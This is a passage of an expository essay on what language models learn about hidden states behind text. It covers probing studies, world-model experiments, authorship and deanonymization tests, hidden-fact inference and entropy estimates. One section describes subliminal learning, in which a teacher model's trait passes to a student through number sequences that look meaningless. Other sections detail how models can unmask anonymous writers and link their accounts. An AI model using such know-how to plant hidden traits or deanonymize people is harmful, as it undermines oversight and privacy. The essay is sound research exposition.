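In the theorem, both the predictor and the checkers are recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and keep a working memory. The predictor's required size grows only moderately with the length of the passage and the size of the checker, and it doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the running time can grow exponentially with k, because the improved network in the proof goes through every possible k-token continuation. Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some texts. For example, a small checker can check prime factors by multiplying them together, but nobody knows a fast way to find them.

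The theorem also assumes that training finds the network within the size limits that has the lowest loss over every text that could occur. Actual training adjusts the weights step by step on a finite sample of text. Cao and Vempala leave open how large a sample would be needed.

These assumptions explain how the theorem can be true even though the planning networks failed. A checker could easily follow a network's path to see whether it ends at the goal, and on graphs with five arms it would find that the path misses the goal four times out of five. If we extend the theorem to these networks, it implies that larger networks with a lower loss on new graphs exist. But the networks that failed had already reproduced all 200,000 training answers without learning to plan, so there was almost no loss left to reduce on the sample.

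Even a network that satisfied all the assumptions would only match real text. If the ideal text-only predictor wrote the nurse's replies, they would pass every check that uses only the transcripts, but they would carry much less information about the patient than her own replies do. Passing these checks also doesn't show how the network works inside.

### What would count as recovering a hidden state

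Researchers often study the inside of a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity is correlated with the fact, but the network may not represent the fact itself. Suppose a network registers only whether the nurse mentioned breakfast. A probe could use this to recover the patient's condition 80 percent of the time, even though nothing in the network represents a patient.

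A text-only predictor can at best estimate her condition, so a test of the network should look for that estimate, p(improved | prefix). In the longer version of the example, remarks about breakfast, glasses and food are equally informative. If the network has an estimate, the corresponding activity should be the same whether the nurse mentions only breakfast or only the glasses, because both remarks justify the same probability. The activity would differ between the two cases in a network that only registers words.

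The network should also use the estimate. If researchers change the relevant activity to what it would be for a patient who has not improved, the predicted reply should shift toward "worse". The same estimate should help with other questions that depend on her condition, such as whether she can go home tomorrow. A network may satisfy a probe without having recovered the hidden state, but if it passes all of these tests, it has recovered that state as far as text allows.

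### Board games and belief states

The best-known experiments use Othello, a game in which players place pieces on a 64-square board and turn over their opponent's pieces. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. The researchers trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the network's internal activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones recovered the board with high accuracy. When the researchers altered the network's activity to match a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board.

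The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network encodes whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", trained on 3.5 million games, recovered the board, and shifting the network's activations along the directions those probes found changed its moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these interventions as proof that the board representation affects the output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the tests to seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, compares their internal representations, and considers the result more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

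The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but ordinary text usually leaves the circumstances behind it uncertain, so experiments on uncertain hidden states are more relevant to the question. A belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far. In Corielli's sequence, the belief state assigns 90 percent probability to the tokens alternating by rule.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested a small transformer on an artificial process with three hidden states. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers found nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional part of the network's activity, and the match was better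 when the loss was lower. This is impressive because the network had received only tokens, and the pattern is far too specific to arise by accident. But the process was tiny, and its three states accounted for everything that happened.

A network can also compute these probabilities differently from the textbook method, which updates the belief state after each token. A transformer processes earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the part of the network called attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token, with less weight for those further back. This produces a different fractal from the correct one, but by the final layer the network's activity roughly matches the correct belief states.

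For large models there is the theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which can be written as

activity ≈ A × log p(concepts | prefix) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Logarithms suit a network that works by adding things up. Each of the nurse's three remarks, for example, simply adds 2 bits to the logarithm of the odds that the patient has improved.

The theorem assumes that the network's predictions have converged to the true probabilities. People who hold the third view think we can't take this for granted. The theorem also assumes that the text nearly determines the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts don't change too sharply from one possible next token to another. In simulations, the concepts were easier to recover when there was more observed data about them, as the theorem predicts.

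The researchers also examined Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. For each of 27 features, they used pairs of texts that differ only in that feature, such as "king" and "queen". They compared the direction in which the network's activity changes between the two texts with the direction a linear classifier uses to tell them apart. The directions matched for the same feature and mostly did not for different ones. This agrees with the theorem, but some agreement was to be expected because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs used to find the activity directions. The test also concerns the meanings of words, which is very different from working out an unstated fact about a situation.

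### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a map from directions. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". Some transformers learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

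All the networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of places. A probe recovered that network's current intersection 91 percent of the time.

The researchers then applied a stricter test called compression. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The true map scores 1 on this test, and the best network scored 0.5. The researchers also forced detours on the networks by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with the legal turn that the network ranked last. The map they drew from the random-walk network's generated routes contained impossible streets that passed over other streets.

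In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' internal activity and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. The last column of the table shows how many intersections they could recover from a network's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% detours | Intersections recovered |
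|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The random-walk network also uses its map. Beckmann and colleagues altered its activity so that the taxi's encoded position moved to another intersection next to the goal. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the network then output the turn that leads to the goal from the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when they changed the encoded position to a random intersection. Linear probes also identified the intersection that a given turn leads to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections they had not been trained on.

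To find out why this network failed the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of its routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the network's activity placed both routes at the correct intersection. The errors came later, when long continuations took the taxi into situations that had hardly occurred in training. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current position becomes weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over and produce an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of test rides without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

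This makes a network's errors weaker evidence that it lacks a world model, but the other two networks perform badly by both methods. The network that reliably found the shortest routes still had a very poor map, so its success at that task was a bad guide to what it represented, as was the 91 percent from the earlier probe.

The training data seems to make the difference. Shortest routes cover few situations, whereas random walks reach the same intersection in many different ways, so a network trained on random walks gains more from keeping track of position. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on randomly generated games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games failed to recognize most cases where different openings led to the same board. This is a problem for the simplest version of the first view, since human text may resemble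 championship games more than random ones in this respect.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits before Isaac Newton explained them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns what explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

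They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the same procedure started from the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

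Part of this failure may be due to missing information. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. A network given only the positions may therefore have little evidence about the mass, which it needs to calculate the force. This explanation is less convincing for our own solar system, where the masses never change and the force always points toward the sun.

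Vafa and colleagues also tried a more general test. They fine-tuned networks on small sets of examples in which every state of a simple world had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relies on the state should give the same label to new sequences that lead to the same state, and should be able to give different labels to different states. A perfect network would score 1 on both measures. The pretrained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 even for a world of five positions on a line, where it always predicted a legal move. For Othello it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

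This is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, which showed that the board representation affects a network's moves. A network can use a representation for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new one. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept the distinctions that matter for the next token and lost others, much as Dalla Riva's theory predicts.

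But such grouping doesn't rule out a more complete model. Beckmann and colleagues also found it in the random-walk network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns of activity. The grouping even helps, because when the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal. In a smaller network they followed through training, the groups appeared first and the individual intersections became distinguishable later.

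## How much unstated information can be recovered from text

On the first view, most hidden circumstances leave traces in words, while on the second, many leave none. Researchers test this by giving a model text whose circumstances they know and measuring how much of this information it can recover. The best recent models recover a surprising amount, including the names of people who wrote anonymously. But these results are hard to interpret, because a model can be right about an unstated fact without having recovered it from the text.

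### Memory, base rates and inference

Suppose a model is given a few forum posts and correctly predicts that their author is a man who lives in Melbourne. Its training data may have included the same posts, next to a profile that gave his city. It may have predicted "man" because most people on the forum are men. Or it may have inferred the city from something he wrote.

Researchers can test whether a model remembered a fact, guessed the most common answer, or inferred it from the text. The model can't remember text written after its training ended, or facts that nobody published. If it is guessing from how common each answer is, its guess will stay the same when researchers substitute somebody else's posts. On a forum where 80 percent of members are men, always guessing "male" would be right 80 percent of the time, so a model that is right 85 percent of the time has learned little from the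 posts. An inference should change when researchers remove the clue it depends on.

Most inferences also need some memory. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond Memorization* that GPT-4 deduced a commuter's city from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre for which Melbourne is known. This required memory of a fact about Melbourne's traffic, but not of where the commuter lived.

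### Personal attributes in ordinary posts

For their main test, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to infer eight kinds of personal attribute, including age, location and income. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of 1,066 attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 percent. Its accuracy was highest for sex, at 97.8 percent, and lowest for income, at 62.5 percent.

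To test for memorisation, the researchers gave most of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the next 50 tokens. The few close matches were mostly web addresses and well-known jokes, so the models had not memorised the comments word for word. The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, so many of its answers didn't depend on the writer naming a place.

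The paper gives no base-rate score for the Reddit users, but it includes a test where the base rate is known. Given 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people, from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, GPT-4 identified the author's sex 90 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

These percentages measure agreement with human readers, not how much of a person's life is visible in text. The researchers produced the "true" answers by reading each profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and writing down what they could work out. They found 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 people), or 28 percent. They could give a sex for 60 percent of the users but an income for only 10 percent, although they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. GPT-4's 85.5 percent is how often it agreed with the researchers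 on the attributes they were reasonably sure of.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used GPT-4 agents to infer attributes beyond a fixed list. The agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with a reported accuracy of at least 85 percent. This accuracy is again the share of inferred attributes that were correct, so it doesn't account for facts the agents missed.

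### Naming the author of a single text

Authorship is a better test, because records show who wrote a text and a random guess is almost never right. The journalist Kelsey Piper described such tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026). She gave 125 words of an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, and it named her. It also identified her as the author of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

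The model can't have memorised an unpublished draft. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but the model may have been trained on the book. One of Piper's readers suggested that, because Piper is known for asking AI models to guess authors, her name may be a good guess whenever someone asks a model to do so. Tests on a handful of texts by one writer can't rule that out.

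Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Each model received a single review, with no web access and no list of candidate authors.

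| Model | Reviews for which it named the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

A random guess from the full list of reviewers would be right 0.03 percent of the time. Neither memory of the reviews nor a habit of naming famous people can explain these scores.

A model could still do well by matching subjects to researchers, since some subjects have only a few specialists. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords on each paper's topic and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author for 4 papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 18, and when given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded for 26. The subject therefore explains much of the success but not all, though the last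 two conditions differ by only eight papers.

Style also helps models identify who wrote a text, more so for reviews than for papers. The researchers had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. For a separate set of 398 reviews by six people, this lowered the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon from about 41 percent to about 15. For papers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 fell only from 35 percent to 31, presumably because a paper's content is such strong evidence of who wrote it.

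This works only for writers already familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues separately had Fable 5.2 rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It identified the reviewer for 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and for none of those by people it rated unfamiliar. It also named the account behind 31 percent of 1,258 new Reddit comments. The figure was 69 percent for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2 percent for people with none. The model uses what it has memorized about how a person writes and what they care about to infer that a new text fits them. A review by an unfamiliar writer may contain just as many clues to its author, but the model has nothing to match them with.

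A model's failure to name the author is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no traces. Opus 5.5 identified only 17 percent of the people who wrote those Reddit comments, so it missed traces that Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, could use. More time to reason also helps, as Fable 5.2's accuracy on accounts only slightly familiar to it rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort setting to 38 percent at the highest.

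Weaker models may recover almost nothing about who wrote a text. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the best of three open models, given only a text and the candidates' names, picked the right author 43 percent of the time with three candidates and 8 percent with fifteen. Random guessing would score 33 and 7 percent. The amount of text also matters. According to *Claude knows who you are*, a post on LessWrong, Opus 4.7 recognized one user from part of a blog post but not from much shorter extracts.

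Post-training can also hide an ability. The follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused such requests more often and never identified the post's author, whom Opus 4.7 had sometimes recognized. This evidence is anecdotal, and some readers suspected instead that the model had become less capable in general. Either way, a model's score is only a lower bound on the information in a text, since a better or more willing model might extract more.

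### Linking accounts across websites

Many people never write anything that identifies them on its own but reveal a little in each of hundreds of posts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can combine such details. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had a program search about 89,000 accounts for the one that matched each profile.

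The program can leave a question unanswered, so two scores measure its performance. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and recall is the share of all people it correctly identifies.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lists of attributes, such as employers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing model-written summaries by similarity | 26.3% | 4.4% |
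| The same, then having models examine the 100 closest matches | 54.2% | 45.1% |

In another experiment, an AI agent that could search the web identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users by name and gave 25 wrong names. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

They also tested whether tiny clues add up, as the nurse's remarks did. They divided the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets and reduced both to film titles, ratings and opinions. At 90 percent precision, the program matched 3.1 percent of users who had discussed just one film in both sets, but 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more.

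Memory is harder to rule out here. Lermen and colleagues point out that more reasoning improved the matching, which recall alone would not explain. But Desai and colleagues found that reasoning also helps a model recall accounts it barely knows. People who discuss ten films also post more than people who discuss one, so a model may have seen more of their writing in training.

Base rates also affect how far we can trust a match. In most of these tests, everyone had a matching account in the pool. In practice, many people have none, and the program may match them with a stranger anyway. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account. Let t be the share of those people whom the program matches correctly, w the share whom it matches wrongly, and f the share of people without an account whom it matches with someone:

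precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

With t at 50 percent and both w and f at 1 percent, precision is 98 percent if everyone has a matching account. If only one person in a hundred does, precision drops to 33 percent, although the program hasn't changed. A stricter threshold can compensate. Lermen and colleagues found that one version of their method could keep 90 percent precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it identified only about 9 percent of the people it could have found.

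### Facts that no single document contains

In the experiments described so far, the clues were in the model's input. On the first view, training should also connect facts scattered over a corpus, as with the two letters about the key. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by giving Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of short exchanges, each giving the distance or compass direction between one of these renamed cities and a known city.

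A single distance narrows the hidden city's location only to a circle around the known city. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance picks out one of them. No document identified the hidden city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't use a nearby city to locate it.

After training the model, the researchers asked it what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances. It gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. It also assigned a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, which required combining the city's location with what it already knew.

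The design guards against memorized answers in two ways. The hidden names contained random numbers, so no earlier text could have revealed what they stood for, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that they didn't match published ones. To account for base rates, they compared how often the model said "Paris" when that was the correct answer and when it wasn't. A model that always named the same one of the five cities would be right 20 percent of the time.

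GPT-3.5 probably put the facts together during fine-tuning, rather than only when asked. It essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and didn't allow written reasoning.

Even so, the choice of cities made the task easier. The model's average error on distances to faraway cities was 283 kilometres. That is accurate enough to distinguish Paris from other world capitals of similar fame, but probably not from a small town in Normandy. If the hidden place had been such a town, "Paris" would have been a natural wrong answer.

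In a second experiment, each training example carried much less information. The researchers fine-tuned models on the results of individual coin tosses, with some coins landing heads 70 percent of the time and others 80 percent. If both types of coin are equally likely, a single toss carries only about 0.01 bits about which type it is, and distinguishing them with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When the researchers asked the trained models about the coin's bias, the probabilities the models gave revealed the correct type of coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models' direct answers were much less accurate, so those answers understated what the models had learned.

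Other models learned arithmetic functions from single input-output pairs. They could often write down the definition of a simple function, including unusual ones such as x + 883 that they were unlikely to have guessed by luck. They struggled with more complicated functions. When the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than the baseline at identifying the two, but still did poorly.

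The paper describes the ability as unreliable and unlikely to have extended to much more complex cases in the models of the time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, though the two models may have differed in other ways. The training sets were also far more helpful than a normal corpus, where clues about one hidden fact are scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences.

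### Traits carried by meaningless numbers

Text can also carry information that no human reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that researchers reported in 2025. They prompt one model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on these sequences. There is no mention of cats in the sequences, but when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. The effect appeared with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and with the smaller open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

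In terms of information theory, this is possible because the prompt slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers. Someone with access to the teacher could calculate how probable each sequence is with and without the prompt. A single sequence might be almost equally probable either way, but the small differences would add up over thousands of sequences. The numbers would look arbitrary to anyone who couldn't make this comparison.

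A short calculation shows why it should matter whether teacher and student share the same starting weights. Suppose they do, and the prompt acts like a small change d in the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

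step = ε JᵀJd

where ε is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = ε |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers moves the student toward the teacher's change, unless that change has no effect on the numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, and this guarantee doesn't hold. Even if they start from the same weights, the calculation doesn't show that the step is large enough to change the student's output about animals.

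The student can't have memorised a statement about cats, because the numbers contained none. But a model may name cats anyway, so the student should be compared with one trained on numbers from the same teacher without the prompt. Even if the student names cats more often, it has not necessarily inferred anything about its teacher, because the training may just have pushed its weights in the same direction.

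The title of the 2026 paper calls the effect an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. If that is right, the effect is better evidence about one way of training than about text in general. It still shows that a text may carry much more than its readers can find in it, and that a network may pick up some of what they miss.

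### Why typical cases mislead about untypical people

Apart from subliminal learning, these methods all rely on what is typical. A model infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne because most people who write about hook turns on their way to work live there. This works well on average but badly for people unlike those who usually write that way.

Suppose 90 percent of a forum's members are students and 10 percent are retired. Each student has each of three habits, such as posting after midnight, with probability 0.8. For retired members, the probability is 0.2. The habits are independent within each group. A predictor is given which of the habits a member has and picks the more probable group.

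Take a retired man who happens to post after midnight but has neither of the other habits. The base rate gives odds of 9:1 that he is a student. His one student habit multiplies them by 4, and each missing habit divides them by 4:

9 × 4 / (4 × 4) = 2.25

The odds are still 9:4 in favour of "student". The predictor correctly identifies retired members only if they have none of the three habits, which is true of 51 percent of them. It misclassifies the other 49 percent but fewer than 1 percent of the students, so its overall accuracy is 94 percent. No predictor with the same information could do better on average.

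More text helps if it contains something that distinguishes a retired night owl from a student, but text that only shows more student habits makes the prediction for the retired person worse. When a retired member has all three habits, the predictor assigns odds of 576:1 against the person being retired. Its log loss is then 9.2 bits, compared with 3.3 bits if it had used only the base rate.

This is a particular problem for the Reddit study, because its labels came from human readers. If a retired man writes like a student, a reader may label him as young, GPT-4 may agree, and the shared mistake would count as a success. Finding out how often this happens would require asking the users.

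Author identification fails in a similar way. When Piper tested messages from a close friend who had published little, Claude named two other people from the same chat group, including Piper. The Argument attributes this to habits of style that friends pick up from one another. The model had apparently identified the group and then named its better-known members. This gives some protection to someone who wants to remain anonymous, but a model may also attribute an unknown person's words to a friend.

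### Facts that leave no trace

Better models will find more traces of unstated events in text, but they can't recover an event that had no effect on any text. For example, someone waiting alone for a bus might count eleven red cars, tell nobody and soon forget the number. Even a perfect model could only guess it from the usual traffic on that road.

Other private events affect text but can't be identified from it. A woman who has had worrying news from her doctor writes to her brother for the first time in years, and her letter begins "I've been meaning to write". The news caused the letter, but people start letters like this for many reasons. The ideal text-only predictor would give some probability to illness and more to a birthday or a guilty conscience.

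Missing information is greatest when a private event is about to determine the next word. Suppose someone has two equally good job offers, one in Leeds and one in York, and has described both to a friend in detail. She privately tosses a coin to choose, then writes, "I've decided to move to". Everything she has ever written leaves the two cities equally likely, so the ideal text-only predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the next word, while a predictor that knew the result of the toss would have none. Once she has written "York", readers know which job she took. But if she is embarrassed about the coin and gives her friend a sensible reason instead, no text will ever show how she made the decision.

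## How predictable text would be if more were known

The coin that chose between Leeds and York cost a text-only predictor one bit on a single word. People who disagree about language models also disagree about how many such bits ordinary writing contains. A trained model's average loss is the sum of three quantities, and only the total is easy to measure:

loss of the trained model = excess over the floor + missing information + H(next | prefix, Z)

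The last two terms add up to the entropy floor of text-only prediction, which researchers have been estimating since 1951. To find out how much each term contributes, they have to add information about the text's circumstances to the input and measure how much the loss falls.

### Shannon's guessing game

Anyone who speaks a language knows a good deal about which letters tend to follow which. Shannon (1951) used this knowledge in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* to measure how predictable English is. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and Shannon counted the guesses each character took. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. Wrong guesses came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

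These counts don't determine the entropy. Suppose a subject's first guess is right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise the second guess is right. Every letter might be an 80–20 gamble, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or three letters in five might be certain and the other two an even choice between two letters, for an average of 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the truth must lie between such extremes. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

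Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits per character. For someone who knows only how common each letter is, Shannon's bounds on the entropy are 3.19 and 4.03 bits. Shannon then had a subject guess letters in 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the 14 preceding letters, the bounds fell to 1.2 and 2.1 bits. In a similar test with 100 known letters, the first guess was right 80 percent of the time and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

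Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk* that Shannon had only one subject. They repeated his experiment with many more people, recruited online. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney ran Shannon's guessing game with language models of known entropy to see where the true entropy tends to lie between the bounds. He concluded that English has 1.1 bits per character or less.

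Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had subjects bet on the next letter instead, which also reveals how confident they are. A bet on the right letter pays 27 times the stake. Someone who starts with a capital of 1 and has Sₙ after n letters gives the estimate

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

If the subject always bets half the capital on the correct letter, the capital grows by a factor of 13.5 each time, and the estimate is 1 bit per letter. This estimate is the log loss of the subject's bets, so the game scores people the same way developers score language models.

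### The constant in scaling laws

A newer method extrapolates from the losses of trained models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As both increase, the last two terms shrink toward zero and the loss approaches E. If such a network would be the ideal text-only predictor given unlimited size and data, E is an estimate of the entropy floor.

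Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart, repeated the fit and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The two formulas nearly agree about the loss of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built according to their results. With 70 billion parameters and roughly 1.4 trillion training tokens, its loss is 1.92 nats by the old formula and 1.97 by the new one. They disagree proportionally much more about the room left for improvement, which is the excess of the loss over E. The old formula puts it at 0.23 nats and the new one at 0.16.

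Later estimates of this kind vary too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three training recipes and extrapolates to floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If all three recipes would reach the best possible predictor with unlimited data and compute, the floors should be the same.

The estimated floor also depends on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on programs, and one gives a substantial floor while the other gives almost none. The paper leans toward the second because a long prefix usually occurs only once, so it has only one continuation in the corpus. This is a weak reason, since a coin toss recorded once also has only one recorded outcome. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026), which fits scaling laws to models of text and images, treats its floors as assumptions and doesn't claim that finite training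 runs can identify them.

The newest estimate comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They measured the losses of 77 public models and 98 small models of their own on web text from August 2026, which the public models were unlikely to have seen in training. Their working value for the floor is 0.46 bits per byte (0.317 nats), within a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits. In English, a byte is usually one character. Other figures in the paper imply a loss of about 0.60 bits per byte on such text for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The floor would then be about three quarters of that model's loss, or 62 to 80 percent across the range.

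The remaining quarter comes mostly from models failing to use information in the prefix. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that for a perfectly calibrated model, the excess equals the information about the next token that is in the prefix but not in the model's prediction. They also corrected the probabilities of 45 public models without access to the text, which reduced the loss by less than 0.34 percent. This suggests the models are not simply overconfident or too cautious.

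### Why there is no single figure for English

Chinchilla's 1.82 is in nats per token and the newer 0.317 is in nats per byte, which is the main reason they look far apart. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found an average of 4.79 characters per token for one model on web text. At that rate, 0.317 nats per byte is about 1.52 nats per token. The corpora, vocabularies and context lengths also differ, so the remaining difference may have little to do with better measurement.

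Some kinds of writing are harder to predict than others. Shannon's subjects did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a Llama model to measure 925 stories from Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token. Values were lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry. Scheibner and colleagues also found poems harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, but they caution that this may only be because the models were trained on less poetry.

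Context length may matter most. Shannon thought that the entropy levelled off after about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four language models on prefixes of up to about 10,000 characters. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at that length, with no sign of a plateau, whereas on poetry it seemed to level off. As the prefix grew, an increasing share of tokens became almost certain, while the rest became only a little easier to predict.

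If the loss never levels off, the floor for unlimited context might be zero. Wolfgang Hilberg proposed in 1990 that entropy falls with the square root of the context length, so that 100 times as much context would cut it to a tenth. The measured decline at long range is much slower. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also builds on the hypothesis that entropy follows a power law in context length. But the entropy can't reach zero if texts keep reporting new random events. A diary that records one fair coin toss in every thousand characters has an entropy of at least 0.001 bits per character, however long it gets.

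We can't get the full predictor's floor from these figures. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) stresses that entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single text. The estimates above are for the probabilities of a reader who has only the text. The full predictor's floor can't be higher, but it could be almost as high or close to zero.

### What added context is worth

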